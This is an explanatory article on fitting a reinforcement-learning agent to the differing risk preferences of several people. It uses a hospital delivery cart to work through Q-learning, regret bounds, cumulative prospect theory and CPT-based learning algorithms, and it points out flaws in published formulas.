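# Aligning a learning agent with several people's preferences in an unknown environment

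## The setting: an agent that learns among people

In machine learning, an agent is a program or machine that observes its situation, acts, and receives a number that measures how well the action went. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods the agent uses to improve from that experience. When people share its environment, the agent has to learn what they want from it as well as how the environment works, and different people may want different things.

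For example, suppose a self-driving delivery cart carries supplies from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The short route uses a lift and takes 4 minutes, but with probability 0.1 the lift is out of use and the trip takes 24 minutes. The long route uses a ramp and always takes 6 minutes. Both routes average 6 minutes, since 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6, so minimising average time doesn't determine which one the cart should take.

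People on the ward can disagree about whether the ramp or the lift is better. A nurse who must give a dose within ten minutes is better off with the ramp, because it always meets her deadline and the lift misses it one time in ten. A clerk whose shift ends in five minutes is better off with the lift, because the ramp is always too slow for him. Even two people with no deadline can disagree, because one of them dislikes risk more than the other.

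### The cart as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

The cart needs four states: pharmacy, working lift, blocked lift and ward. At the pharmacy it has two actions. The action "short" takes 1 minute and leads to a working lift with probability 0.9 or a blocked lift with probability 0.1. The ward is 3 minutes away from the working lift and 23 minutes away from the blocked one. The action "long" takes 6 minutes and leads straight to the ward. The reward for each step is minus the number of minutes it took.

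A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always short" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss at the pharmacy door. An episode is one run of fixed length H, here one delivery of at most two steps. K is the number of episodes.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward to expect from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. For the short route it is −1 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−23) = −6, and for the long route it is also −6. (Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. Over two steps it makes little difference, and the example leaves it out.)

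That calculation used the number 0.1, which an agent in an unknown environment does not know. The agent can learn the transition probabilities, and often the rewards too, only by acting.

### Learning by driving

Q-learning gets round the missing number. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, and after every step it corrects the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + best Q in the next state]

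Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the entry for the short route is −5 and the entry for a blocked lift is −23. The cart takes the short route and after one minute finds the lift blocked. The bracket is then −1 − 23 = −24. With α = 0.1, the new entry for the short route is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−24) = −6.9. With α = 0.9 it would be −22.1, a much larger change after one bad trip. The calculation uses no probabilities, which is why Q-learning is called a model-free method. A model-based method would estimate how often the lift fails and plan from that estimate.

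The update leaves the short route at −6.9 and the long one at −6. A cart that always takes the action with the higher estimate will now use the ramp. Q-learning corrects only the entries for actions the cart takes, so the short route's estimate will stay at −6.9, although its true value is −6. The agent can correct such errors through exploration, which means occasionally taking an action that looks worse, or that it has rarely tried, to learn more about it. Taking the action with the best current estimate is called exploitation.

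The simplest scheme picks a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that looks best. This is enough when the agent is choosing between two routes, but it can fail badly in longer tasks, where the agent may need many lucky random choices in a row before it sees anything good. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) restates an older result that Q-learning with this kind of exploration can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with their length. The paper then proves that a different scheme avoids this exponential growth. That scheme starts every entry in the value table at the highest possible value and adds a bonus to each update, which shrinks as the agent tries an action more often.

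What they bound is the regret, the total value lost over all episodes by not having followed the best policy from the start:

Regret(K) = sum over episodes k = 1, …, K of [V*(start) − V(start) under the policy used in episode k]

V is the expected total reward from the starting state, and V* is its value under the best policy. If the lift failed with probability 0.2, the short route would average 8 minutes, and every short trip would add 2 minutes of regret. If it failed with probability 0.05, the short route would average 5 minutes, and every trip by the ramp would add 1 minute of regret. The cart cannot quickly tell these cases apart. Even with a failure probability of 0.1, there is about a 35% chance that ten short trips pass without a blockage. The time of a short trip then has a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so the average of 36 trips has a standard error of 1 minute.

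Jin and colleagues show that, with the better of their two bonus schemes and enough data, regret grows no faster than √(H³SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T = KH is the total number of steps. With four times as many steps, regret only about doubles, so the loss per delivery shrinks. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can achieve regret below the order of √(H²SAT). Some loss is therefore unavoidable while the agent learns, and in a hospital it falls on the people waiting for the cart.

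The size of the loss depends on whose values go into V. If V measures average minutes, the original cart has no regret whatever it does, because both routes average 6. Suppose instead that a delivery is worth 1 if it arrives before the person's deadline and 0 otherwise. With the nurse's deadline, a hundred trips by the lift produce ten fewer on-time deliveries than a hundred by the ramp. With the clerk's deadline, the ramp produces ninety fewer than the lift. The theorem holds for either measure, but the agent needs one before it can start.

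### What may be unknown

The lift's failure rate is a property of the environment, so the cart can learn it by driving up and down. The cart can learn what the nurse and the clerk want only if their wishes reach it as rewards, ratings or choices, and these signals are noisy.

An experiment at the University of Sydney put drivers in almost the same position as the cart. One route always took 5 minutes. The other took 2 minutes with probability 0.6 and 7 minutes with probability 0.4, and the drivers knew the range of times but not the probabilities. Each driver made ten choices in a driving simulator, where they had to drive for the full travel time, and ten in a separate session on a questionnaire that showed the resulting time immediately. In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,660 choices by 83 people and found that they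 chose the uncertain route 61.7% of the time.

Choices that people make while they are still learning depend on both what they want and what they have seen so far. That figure therefore doesn't measure a taste for risk. The uncertain route averages 4 minutes, so a driver who cares only about the average should take it every time once he knows the odds. A driver who keeps to the reliable route may dislike gambling, or may just have had two 7-minute trips on the uncertain route early on.

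The setting also affected which route people chose. Those who began with the questionnaire chose the uncertain route in 167 of 390 answers, then in 259 of 390 trips in the simulator. Sfeir and colleagues fitted a learning rule much like the one above to the drivers' choices and found three types of driver. One type kept exploring. Another stuck with whatever looked best, both in the simulator and on the questionnaire. In the third, both the preferences and the readiness to stick with them changed between the two settings. The analysis left out people who took the same route every time, who may well have the firmest preferences, so the full range of drivers is probably wider.

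People also have different preferences that no timetable records, such as how a robot should move around them. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) at Woven by Toyota had 42 employees walk past a delivery robot in a mock apartment hallway. In a straight corridor, the ratings favoured a robot that moved aside eight metres before the encounter, but at a blind corner they favoured no particular way of moving. An average of the participants' answers would describe neither group, because some wanted the robot to stop, slow or change lane to show that it had detected them, while others preferred it to carry on smoothly and let them step aside.

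People may also change their behaviour once the cart is there. In a street study of food-delivery robots, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports that pedestrians consistently had to give way and that the robots rarely moved first. If hospital staff also gave way, trips by the short route would get faster, and the cart's table would record the shorter times without showing that people had to press themselves against a wall to let it pass. Staff might equally get tired of the cart and stop holding the lift for it, which would slow its trips. The regret bounds above assume that transition probabilities and rewards stay the same from one episode to the next, so they do not cover a building whose occupants adapt to the cart unless the states somehow include the occupants' habits.

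### Live learning and learning from records

So far the cart has learned online, meaning it acts, records what happened, improves its policy and acts again. In offline learning, it gets a fixed set of past records and can't try anything until training is over. This is useful because live data can be expensive to collect in robotics or education and dangerous to collect in driving or health care (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Many methods fall in between, reusing old records while gathering new ones. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the older name, "batch" learning, because it blurs the difference.

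For the cart, the records might be a year of trips by hospital porters. They would show how often the lift fails, without an experiment that makes anyone's medicine late. But if porters avoid the lift during visiting hours, the records have no data on it for those hours, and a policy that sends the cart there then relies on a guess. Levine and colleagues treat this mismatch between the situations in the data and those a new policy leads to as one of the central difficulties of the field. The records also show only how people behave around porters, so information about how they behave around a cart has to come from somewhere else.

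Offline learning can still expose people to exploration. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of AI advice to human decision-makers, used offline learning partly because exploratory actions on real users are risky. But its data came from running an exploratory policy on real participants. The experimenters could at least decide beforehand which actions that policy might try.

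### The people around the agent

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a robotics review, sorts people into collaborators, observers, coworkers and bystanders by how closely they share the robot's task. A bystander shares neither the task nor its goal but occupies some of the same space, like a person who meets the robot in a corridor. An agent that learns from people needs a different division, based on what passes between each person and the agent.

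A person may hold preferences that the agent is there to serve, as the nurse and the clerk do. A person may also give feedback, by a rating, a correction or a press of the stop button, even if their own preferences aren't the ones that count. A ward manager, for instance, can rate deliveries on behalf of patients who never see the cart. A person may be a source of sensitive data if what the agent learns could let an outsider infer something about them. For example, the times of a ward's orders could reveal when a certain patient takes a certain drug. Or a person may just be in the agent's way. In what follows, "user" means anyone whose preferences the agent is there to serve or whose data it learns from.

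Most people in the building will have more than one of these roles. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out that staff load the robots, confirm receipt and rescue them when a mission fails. The nurse who waits for the medicine may therefore also be the person who gets the cart out of the lift. When she rates the delivery, she gives feedback, and the rating and its timestamp are also data about her shift. When she walks past somebody else's delivery, she is a bystander.

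A visitor who only walks past is easier to forget, but his steps can slow the cart and so alter its table, which makes him a source of data without his agreement. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* calls people drawn into a field site in this way "involuntary contributors". *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) criticises human–robot interaction research for tending to focus on the main user and to consider everyone else's needs in relation to that user. A learning agent designed this way can overlook the visitor, because a privacy guarantee for the nurse's ratings does not protect him and a policy fitted to those ratings leaves out anyone who never rates.

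### Where the question comes from

This form of the problem comes from control theory. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) asked how an agent in an unknown environment could learn behaviour that fits the preferences of "one or more human users". They too begin with two routes, one faster on average but prone to long delays and the other slightly slower but steadier. Their agent minimises a cost based on cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, instead of the usual expected cost.

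A year later, Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, studied the same question for systems such as autonomous cars and drones. They also protected the agent's rewards with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the data behind it.

Both papers refer to "users", but their mathematics describes only one human, using a fixed set of risk parameters with the same values in each paper. Both train a single agent to cross a small square area with obstacles. The experiments had no human participants, so the conclusion that the agent behaves like a person in the same place relies on a judgement of what a person would do there. The papers' method could produce a cart for the nurse using the nurse's parameters, or one for the clerk using the clerk's, but neither paper gives a rule for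 one cart that has to serve both.

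## Representing a person's attitude to risk

The risk parameters in those two papers come from cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Tversky and Kahneman built it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) to describe patterns of choice that a plain average of outcomes doesn't capture. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as the time they expected a delivery to take. Each further minute of delay bothers them a little less than the one before. They also give an unlikely extreme outcome more weight than its probability justifies.

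### The CPT-value

To find the CPT-value of a gamble, first subtract the reference point from every outcome, so that each becomes a gain or a loss x. Then, if no two outcomes are equal:

CPT-value = sum over gains of u⁺(x) × [w⁺(chance of x or better) − w⁺(chance of better than x)]
− sum over losses of u⁻(x) × [w⁻(chance of x or worse) − w⁻(chance of worse than x)]

The utility functions u⁺ and u⁻ measure how large a gain or a loss feels to the person. The weighting functions w⁺ and w⁻ distort probabilities but leave 0 and 1 unchanged. Each square bracket is the weight that replaces an outcome's probability. The brackets use cumulative probabilities because the 1979 version of the theory, which distorted each probability separately, could assign a higher value to a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative.

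Ramasubramanian and colleagues use |x|^0.88 for both utility functions. Their weighting function is

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

with η = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. All three numbers are medians that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students.

The cart example doesn't appear in any of these papers, but their functions apply to it directly. If every minute of a trip counts as a loss, measured from zero, the short route has a loss of 24 minutes with probability 0.1 and 4 minutes with probability 0.9. The 24-minute trip gets a weight of w⁻(0.1) = 0.170, so it counts as if it happened about one time in six. The 4-minute trip gets the remaining 0.830.

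Short route: 0.170 × 24^0.88 + 0.830 × 4^0.88 = 0.170 × 16.39 + 0.830 × 3.39 = 5.60

Long route: 6^0.88 = 4.84

Both routes average 6 minutes, but the long route has the smaller perceived loss, so a cart that serves this user takes the ramp. This choice results from the probability weighting. With the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the short route's perceived loss would be 4.69 and the cart would take the lift, because the power of 0.88 by itself makes one long delay feel less bad than many short ones.

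The reference point can also change the choice. Suppose a different lift takes 2 minutes or 10 with equal probability, which again averages 6. With a reference point of zero, the lift's wait comes to 4.45, so the user prefers it to the ramp. But if she expects to wait 10 minutes, the lift offers an even chance of saving 8 minutes, while the ramp saves 4 for certain. These gains are worth 2.62 and 3.39, so she prefers the ramp. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, include the reference point in their definition of the CPT-value. They assume that the designer already knows the user's utility and weighting functions, for example from surveys or earlier studies.

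### Expected utility and the average of the worst outcomes

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its true probability and adds up the results. Only the shape of the utility function can represent a person's attitude to risk. For example, she avoids gambles on time if each extra minute bothers her more than the last, and accepts them if each bothers her less.

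A utility function alone can't represent some common attitudes to risk, as a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953 shows. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 0.10 chance of $5 million to a 0.11 chance of $1 million. If people maximize expected utility, with u(0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be larger than 0.10 × u($5m), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can do both. Each choice offers the same trade, which is to give up a 0.11 chance of $1 million for a 0.10 chance of $5 million. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) explains that whether people accept the trade depends on how likely they already are to get something good.

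Engineers often use a different measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. For the original cart, the worst tenth of trips by the short route averages 24 minutes, so a cart that minimises this average takes the ramp. CVaR at that level leaves out the other nine-tenths of trips.

The two lifts separate the rules. The ramp takes 6 minutes in both cases, and a lower number is better.

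| Rule | Ramp | Lift: 4 min (0.9) or 24 min (0.1) | Lift: 2 min (0.5) or 10 min (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes | 6 | 6, a tie | 6, a tie |
| Expected utility, with minutes to the power 0.88 | 4.84 | 4.69, take the lift | 4.71, take the lift |
| CVaR, worst tenth of trips | 6 | 24, take the ramp | 10, take the ramp |
| CPT, counted from zero | 4.84 | 5.60, take the ramp | 4.45, take the lift |

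Both lifts have the same average as the ramp, so an expected-utility user whose curve bends the same way throughout must give the same answer for both, and only the CPT user's answer changes. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) point out in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* that CPT can also reproduce rival measures. The CPT-value becomes CVaR if the weighting function puts all the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes, and it becomes the ordinary average if the function leaves probabilities unchanged and utilities are linear.

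### A sure $500 or a chance of $5,000

Ramasubramanian and colleagues introduce CPT with an example about money. Someone can have $500 for certain, or a 0.1 chance of $5,000 and otherwise nothing. People tend to take the certain gain, they write, and when the same amounts are losses, people tend to gamble. The paper doesn't put its own functions to the test here. Doing so gives the opposite answer both times:

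- **Gains:** the certain $500 is worth 500^0.88 = 237, and the gamble is worth 0.186 × 5,000^0.88 = 335. The user gambles.
- **Losses:** the certain loss feels like 237, and the gamble feels like 0.170 × 5,000^0.88 = 306. The user accepts the certain loss.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) predicts that a person's attitude to risk depends on both the probability of an outcome and whether it is a gain or a loss. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and they seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern. The two unlikely cases help to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

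The students in their experiment chose between a gamble and a series of guaranteed amounts, which showed how much each gamble was worth to them. The median student valued a 10% chance of $50 at $9, though it pays $5 on average. When gains were likely, the students avoided risk in 88% of choices, and when losses were likely, they sought it in 87%. At probabilities of 0.1 or less, they did the opposite, seeking risk in 78% of choices about gains and avoiding it in 80% of choices about losses. Individually, 22 of the 25 students showed the whole pattern.

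"Safe with gains, risky with losses" therefore describes only half of the behaviour CPT predicts, and a 0.1 chance falls in the other half. Prashanth and colleagues use nearly the same example with a 0.5 chance of $1,000, where the claim agrees with CPT's functions. The gamble comes to 184 as a gain and 198 as a loss, compared with 237 for a certain $500.

People might still behave as the 2021 example describes. Tversky and Kahneman expect the pattern for unlikely outcomes only when the amounts aren't extreme, and none of their gambles went above $400. Their fitted formula was already loose at $200. The median student valued a 10% chance of $200 at $20, its average payoff, while the formula gives about $30. For the 10% chance of $5,000, the formula gives about $741. But they also cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their monthly income in a session,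 and even at those stakes the students priced 5% chances at three times their average payoff. So it isn't clear whether most people would gamble for the $5,000, but an agent built on these functions would.

The functions in both founding papers also lack a part of the original model. Tversky and Kahneman multiply the felt size of every loss by a loss-aversion factor, with a median of 2.25, and the control papers leave this out. It makes no difference to the cart or to the $500 example, because there every outcome lies on the same side of zero and the factor would multiply both options. It matters as soon as a gamble mixes gains with losses. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. With the 2021 functions, $109 is enough. (With the factor restored, the formula asks for about $274, which is too much.)

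Oddly, the 2021 paper also records costs as positive numbers in its experiments, although its definition puts positive numbers through the gain functions. If the definition is applied as written, the cart's short route comes to 5.81 instead of 5.60, and the choice stays the same.

### From how people choose to how an agent should choose

Tversky and Kahneman call CPT "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", but the founding papers use it to decide what an agent should do. This assumes that the fitted parameters hold for the particular person the agent serves, that the pattern of choices they describe reflects something she wants rather than a mistake she would be glad to avoid, and that the agent's job is to choose as she would.

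#### Preference or mistake

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious client who discovers that her financial adviser risked all her retirement savings on one bet, which happened to pay off. If caution is only her strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds people taking risks with her savings, the bet deprived her of something however it turned out. An agent acting for her should share her caution if she values it for itself, but if it is only a strategy, the agent may use a better one if it has one.

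Saving for retirement also shows that caution in each choice can lead to a worse overall result. Someone who picks the safe option for every investment will very probably end up with much less than someone who accepts some risk. The same can happen with the cart. If the ramp took 7 minutes, its perceived loss would be 5.54, still below the lift's 5.60, so the CPT cart would keep using the ramp. A hundred deliveries would then take 700 minutes, compared with an average of 600 by lift. If blockages are independent, the probability that the lift would be slower over all hundred deliveries is only about 4%. Applying the same functions once to the total time, instead of to each trip, would lead the cart to use the lift.

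A ward manager who looks at the totals has good reason to call the cart's caution a mistake, but a patient who needs one urgent dose does not, because ninety-nine quick deliveries to other people do not help him. Whether the weighting is an error depends partly on who is harmed by a bad trip, and CPT has no term for who that is.

Prashanth and colleagues defend the weighting on different grounds, namely that small probabilities are hard to estimate and a small error can reverse a decision. In their example, a certain $11 is worth more on average than a 0.001 chance of $10,000, but less than a 0.002 chance. They argue that CPT can allow for such errors because it inflates small probabilities. An agent in an unknown environment does face this problem, but CPT is a crude remedy. The cart would inflate the lift's failure rate by the same amount after ten trips as after ten thousand, when it hardly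 needs the margin any more. The weighting also inflates small chances of good outcomes, which encourages the agent to take risks.

Some of what looks like bias may be good planning. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studied an agent that maximizes only its average discounted reward and does not distort probabilities. Its state is a whole number, such as an amount of money, and if it reaches zero, it can never recover. At each step it can make a safe move or a risky one.

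In two of Chen's examples, the same agent avoids risk when things are improving and seeks it when they are getting worse. In the first, the safe move always gains 1, while the risky move gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise. The risky move is better on average, at +5.1, but the best policy plays safe in the 30 states nearest ruin because a single loss there could cause ruin. In the second, the safe move always loses 16, while the risky move gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise. The risky move is worse on average, at −18, but the best policy gambles in the 16 states nearest ruin because the safe move leads to ruin anyway and a win at least delays it.

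Chen also derives a counterpart to loss aversion, the ratio between the future value that the agent loses by a loss and the future value it gains by a win. Far from ruin, this ratio settles at

λ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where z lies between 0 and 1 and solves β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1

Here p is the chance of winning, r the size of the loss divided by the size of the win, and β the discount factor. With wins and losses of equal size, p = 0.65 and β = 0.95, the ratio is 2.14, close to the psychologists' 2.25. Chen warns against reading too much into the similarity, because the first number describes the slope of a plan's value and the second describes a feeling. The result shows that catastrophic states are enough to produce such behaviour, but not that they are why people behave this way.

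The nurse's preference for the ramp and the clerk's for the lift fit this account well. A cart given their deadlines will reproduce both choices by ordinary averaging, without a psychological model. If it also used CPT, it might count the nurse's caution twice. But Chen's model leaves out probability weighting, the part of CPT that made the cart take the ramp. Catastrophic states don't explain why a user with no deadline would still dislike the one-in-ten delay.

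#### Whose numbers, and for how long

Even if an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk, it needs figures for her own attitude, not those for the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study. Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in a later session, and the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. A student's attitude to likely gains barely predicted his attitude to likely losses, and they concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. A few questions about lotteries may therefore be a poor guide to how someone feels about the risk of late medicine.

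The estimates also depend on how they are measured. Clatterbuck and colleagues find them inconsistent across people, methods and contexts, and report that hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly. Chen cites two meta-analyses in which measured loss aversion varies with the range of gains and losses on offer. Chen also cites a 2015 experiment in which Walasek and Stewart could make loss aversion disappear or reverse by changing that range. The Sydney drivers also chose differently in the simulator and on the questionnaire.

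These findings count against treating 0.88 and 0.69 as facts about a person, but not against the broad pattern, which nearly all the students showed. They also don't favour plain averaging, which assumes that people are neutral towards risk and so fits most of them badly. In a standard set of lottery choices that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, 13% to 29% of participants were neutral towards risk and 56% to 81% avoided it.

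Differences between users can change what the cart should do. The three students who broke the fourfold pattern mostly gambled when a loss was unlikely, which is the kind of choice the lift presents. A cart set to the median would take them up the ramp against their wishes. Even a user who fits the formula would prefer the lift (4.82) to the ramp (4.84) if their loss exponent were 0.95 instead of 0.69. Deciding what to do when such users share one cart is a collective choice problem that requires tools beyond CPT.

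One alternative to borrowed numbers is to learn them along with everything else the user wants. In *preference learning*, a person compares pairs of behaviours and the agent works out a reward function that would explain her answers. The usual method assumes that she judges uncertain behaviours by expected utility. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, replaced that assumption with CPT. In both versions, the chance that she prefers A to B is

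P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[V(A) − V(B)])

where V is the value of each option to her, σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, and β, unrelated to Chen's discount factor, sets how consistent her answers are. The CPT version of the learner estimates her risk parameters and her reward weights together.

The cart example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the user gives the lift's 24-minute trip a weight of 0.170, but the learner thinks she uses the true probability, 0.1. To explain her answers, the learner has to conclude that a 24-minute trip feels like a loss of 25.5, when it feels like 16.4. The error is harmless as long as the lift fails one time in ten. But if the lift fails half the time and the ramp takes 13 minutes, the user prefers the lift under CPT, with a loss of 9.29 against 9.56 for the ramp. The learner calculates a loss of 14.4 for the lift, so it sends her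 up the ramp.

Tung and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. For each of seven actions in a scene, they ran 50 simulations and recorded features such as collisions, clearance and progress towards the goal. Some simulated users then compared the actions by expected utility and others by CPT. The CPT learner chose much better actions in new scenes than the expected-utility learner when users followed CPT, but worse ones when users followed expected utility, because its extra parameters then only slowed learning.

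They call these results preliminary, and no humans took part. The simulated users also fit one of the two models exactly, unlike real people. The test scores actions by the user's own valuation, so it assumes that the robot should accommodate her distortions as well as her wishes, but the method doesn't depend on this assumption. Once a learner has separated what she values from how she weighs probabilities, a designer can keep the values and decide whether to copy the weights.

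#### The agent's job

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an agent that stands in for its user from one that is a tool for getting results. A stand-in should choose as the user would, because its role is to act faithfully for her. A tool may be better with a risk attitude that its developer sets or limits. They also describe three rules, taken from Thoma, for choosing the agent's risk attitude: defer to the user's attitude, adopt the attitude an outside standard requires, or use any reasonable attitude.

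Deferring avoids paternalism, since nobody has to decide on the user's behalf that her caution is irrational. But it is least convincing when other people bear the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues say it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit. The hospital cart is closer to that car than to a personal assistant. The nurse may accept some risk of a late delivery, but the patient waits for the dose, and a bystander in the corridor has to get out of the way if the cart hurries. Copying the nurse's attitude may be justified where the delay affects only her, but her parameters aren't enough to decide how much risk the cart may impose on patients and bystanders.

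## Learning risk-sensitive behaviour without a model of the environment

An agent with the right risk parameters for its user still has to learn which actions suit that user, and an ordinary Q-table doesn't hold enough information for this. After many trips, the cart's table has about −6 for both the lift and the ramp, and it doesn't show that one of these averages includes a 24-minute delay. CPT needs the whole range of outcomes because each outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others.

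*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) uses standard Q-learning to estimate payoffs in repeated games and applies prospect theory only when the agent chooses an action. With this approach, the cart would choose between two actions that both have an estimated value of −6. Ramasubramanian and colleagues instead change what the Q-table stores.

### A CPT-value for each action

Their table has an entry called CPT-Q for each action in each state. It measures cost, so lower is better:

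CPT-Q(s, a) = CPT-value of [cost of a in s + γ × average CPT-Q in the next state]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the average is over the actions the policy might take next. An ordinary Q-value has the same form but uses an expected value instead of the CPT-value. Since the CPT-Q of the next state is itself a CPT-value, the agent distorts risk again at every step.

The paper's definition and its algorithm treat the next state differently. The definition averages over the possible next states before applying CPT, so if each step has a fixed cost, nothing random remains and CPT has no probabilities to distort. The algorithm keeps each next state as a separate outcome. This is presumably the intended treatment, since the paper describes its method as replacing the expectation at every step with a CPT-value.

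For the cart, this difference changes the route. Suppose both routes have two steps, with the ramp split into 1 minute and 5 minutes, and there is no discount. The functions are the ones the 2021 paper applies to positive costs:

- **Ramp:** (1 + 5^0.88)^0.88 = 4.21
- **Lift, by the definition:** (1 + 0.9 × 3^0.88 + 0.1 × 23^0.88)^0.88 = 4.08
- **Lift, by the algorithm:** 0.814 × (1 + 3^0.88)^0.88 + 0.186 × (1 + 23^0.88)^0.88 = 4.76

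The definition sends the cart to the lift and the algorithm sends it up the ramp.

### Estimating the CPT-value from samples

A Q-learning update uses one observed next state. With a single observation, CPT gives the only outcome a weight of 1, so the probability weighting has no effect. Over many such updates, the agent would learn the average of the distorted costs, which is a form of expected utility. The agent therefore needs several observations of the same action before each update.

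Prashanth and colleagues estimate a CPT-value by sorting the observations and weighting them by rank. Let X₁ be the smallest of n outcomes and Xₙ the largest. If all of them are positive, then:

estimate = sum over i = 1, …, n of u⁺(Xᵢ) × [w⁺((n − i + 1)/n) − w⁺((n − i)/n)]

For negative outcomes, the agent subtracts the sum of u⁻(Xᵢ) × [w⁻(i/n) − w⁻((i − 1)/n)]. If nine of ten complete trips by the short route take 4 minutes and one takes 24, the long trip gets a weight of w⁺(0.1) = 0.186 and the other nine share 0.814. The estimate is then 5.81, which is also the exact value for a lift that fails one time in ten.

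Copying the printed formulas directly into a program can cause errors. Ramasubramanian and colleagues give the first fraction as (n + i − 1)/n, which is above 1 for every sample after the first, but weighting functions are defined only between 0 and 1. Prashanth and colleagues' first algorithm stops at n − 1, so it would leave out the 24-minute trip in the example, though the missing term hardly matters with many samples. The formula above follows from their version for discrete outcomes, which uses observed frequencies in place of probabilities.

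Small samples also bias the estimate. If ten trips include no blockage, the estimate is 3.39, and if they include two, it is 6.78. Over all possible samples of ten, the average estimate is 5.28, below the true 5.81. The weighting function rises steeply near zero, so samples that miss the rare delay lower the estimate by more than samples with an extra delay raise it.

Prashanth and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε² if the weighting function has a limited slope. Tversky and Kahneman's function is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, and for such functions the bound is 1/ε^(2/α), where α is 0.61 for the gain function used here. Halving the error could then take nearly ten times as many samples, rather than the four times needed when the slope is limited.

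### CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic

Ramasubramanian and colleagues build this estimator into two learning algorithms. The name SARSA stands for the state, action, reward, next state and next action that the method uses in its update. CPT-SARSA works as follows:

1. In the current state, choose an action according to the policy.
2. Take that action N times from the same state. Each time, record its cost plus the discounted average CPT-Q in the state that follows.
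3. Sort the N results and estimate their CPT-value.
4. Move the table entry towards the estimate. The learning rate is 1 divided by the number of visits to that action in that state.
5. Continue from the next state that gave the lowest of the N results.

CPT-Actor-Critic updates its "critic", the CPT-Q table, in the same way. Its "actor" is a second table with a preference p(s, a) for each action, and the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(p). After each update, p changes by a learning rate times the difference between the action's CPT-Q and that of a fixed reference action. The printed rule has the wrong sign for this problem because CPT-Q is a cost, so the rule would make higher-cost actions more likely.

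Step 2 is very difficult to carry out outside a simulator. After the hospital cart has taken the lift, it is on another floor. To repeat the action, it has to drive back to the pharmacy, where conditions may have changed, while the ward waits for its medicine. A simulator avoids both problems by resetting the cart, but somebody must first build one in which the lift is blocked about as often as in the real building. So even though the agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, its designer must know them well enough to draw samples from them.

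Continuing from the best result also gives the cart almost no practice in recovering from bad luck. Once a blocked lift has a worse rating in the table than a working one, training continues from the blocked lift only if all N attempts meet it. With ten attempts, the chance of that is one in ten billion. The convergence proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so some episodes would have to start at a blocked lift.

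A cart in a real building could instead record each delivery as one observation and use all its observations of an action whenever it updates that action. But counts of how often an action led to each next state are estimates of the transition probabilities, so this method would be partly model-based. The cart would also learn slowly about rare delays, and its old records would skew its estimates if the hospital repaired the lift.

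### When the estimates converge

Ramasubramanian and colleagues argue that their update is a contraction, meaning that when the agent applies it to two different tables, the largest difference between their entries becomes at most γ times what it was. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, a table that the update leaves unchanged, so repeated updates converge to that table from any starting values. For part of the proof, they cite an earlier theorem by Lin, Jie and Marcus. Their own conditions are that the utility functions are invertible and differentiable, with slopes that never increase.

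Those conditions don't limit how steep the functions can be. For example, u⁺(x) = 2x satisfies them, but with γ = 0.9 the update multiplies differences by 1.8, so the estimates grow without limit.

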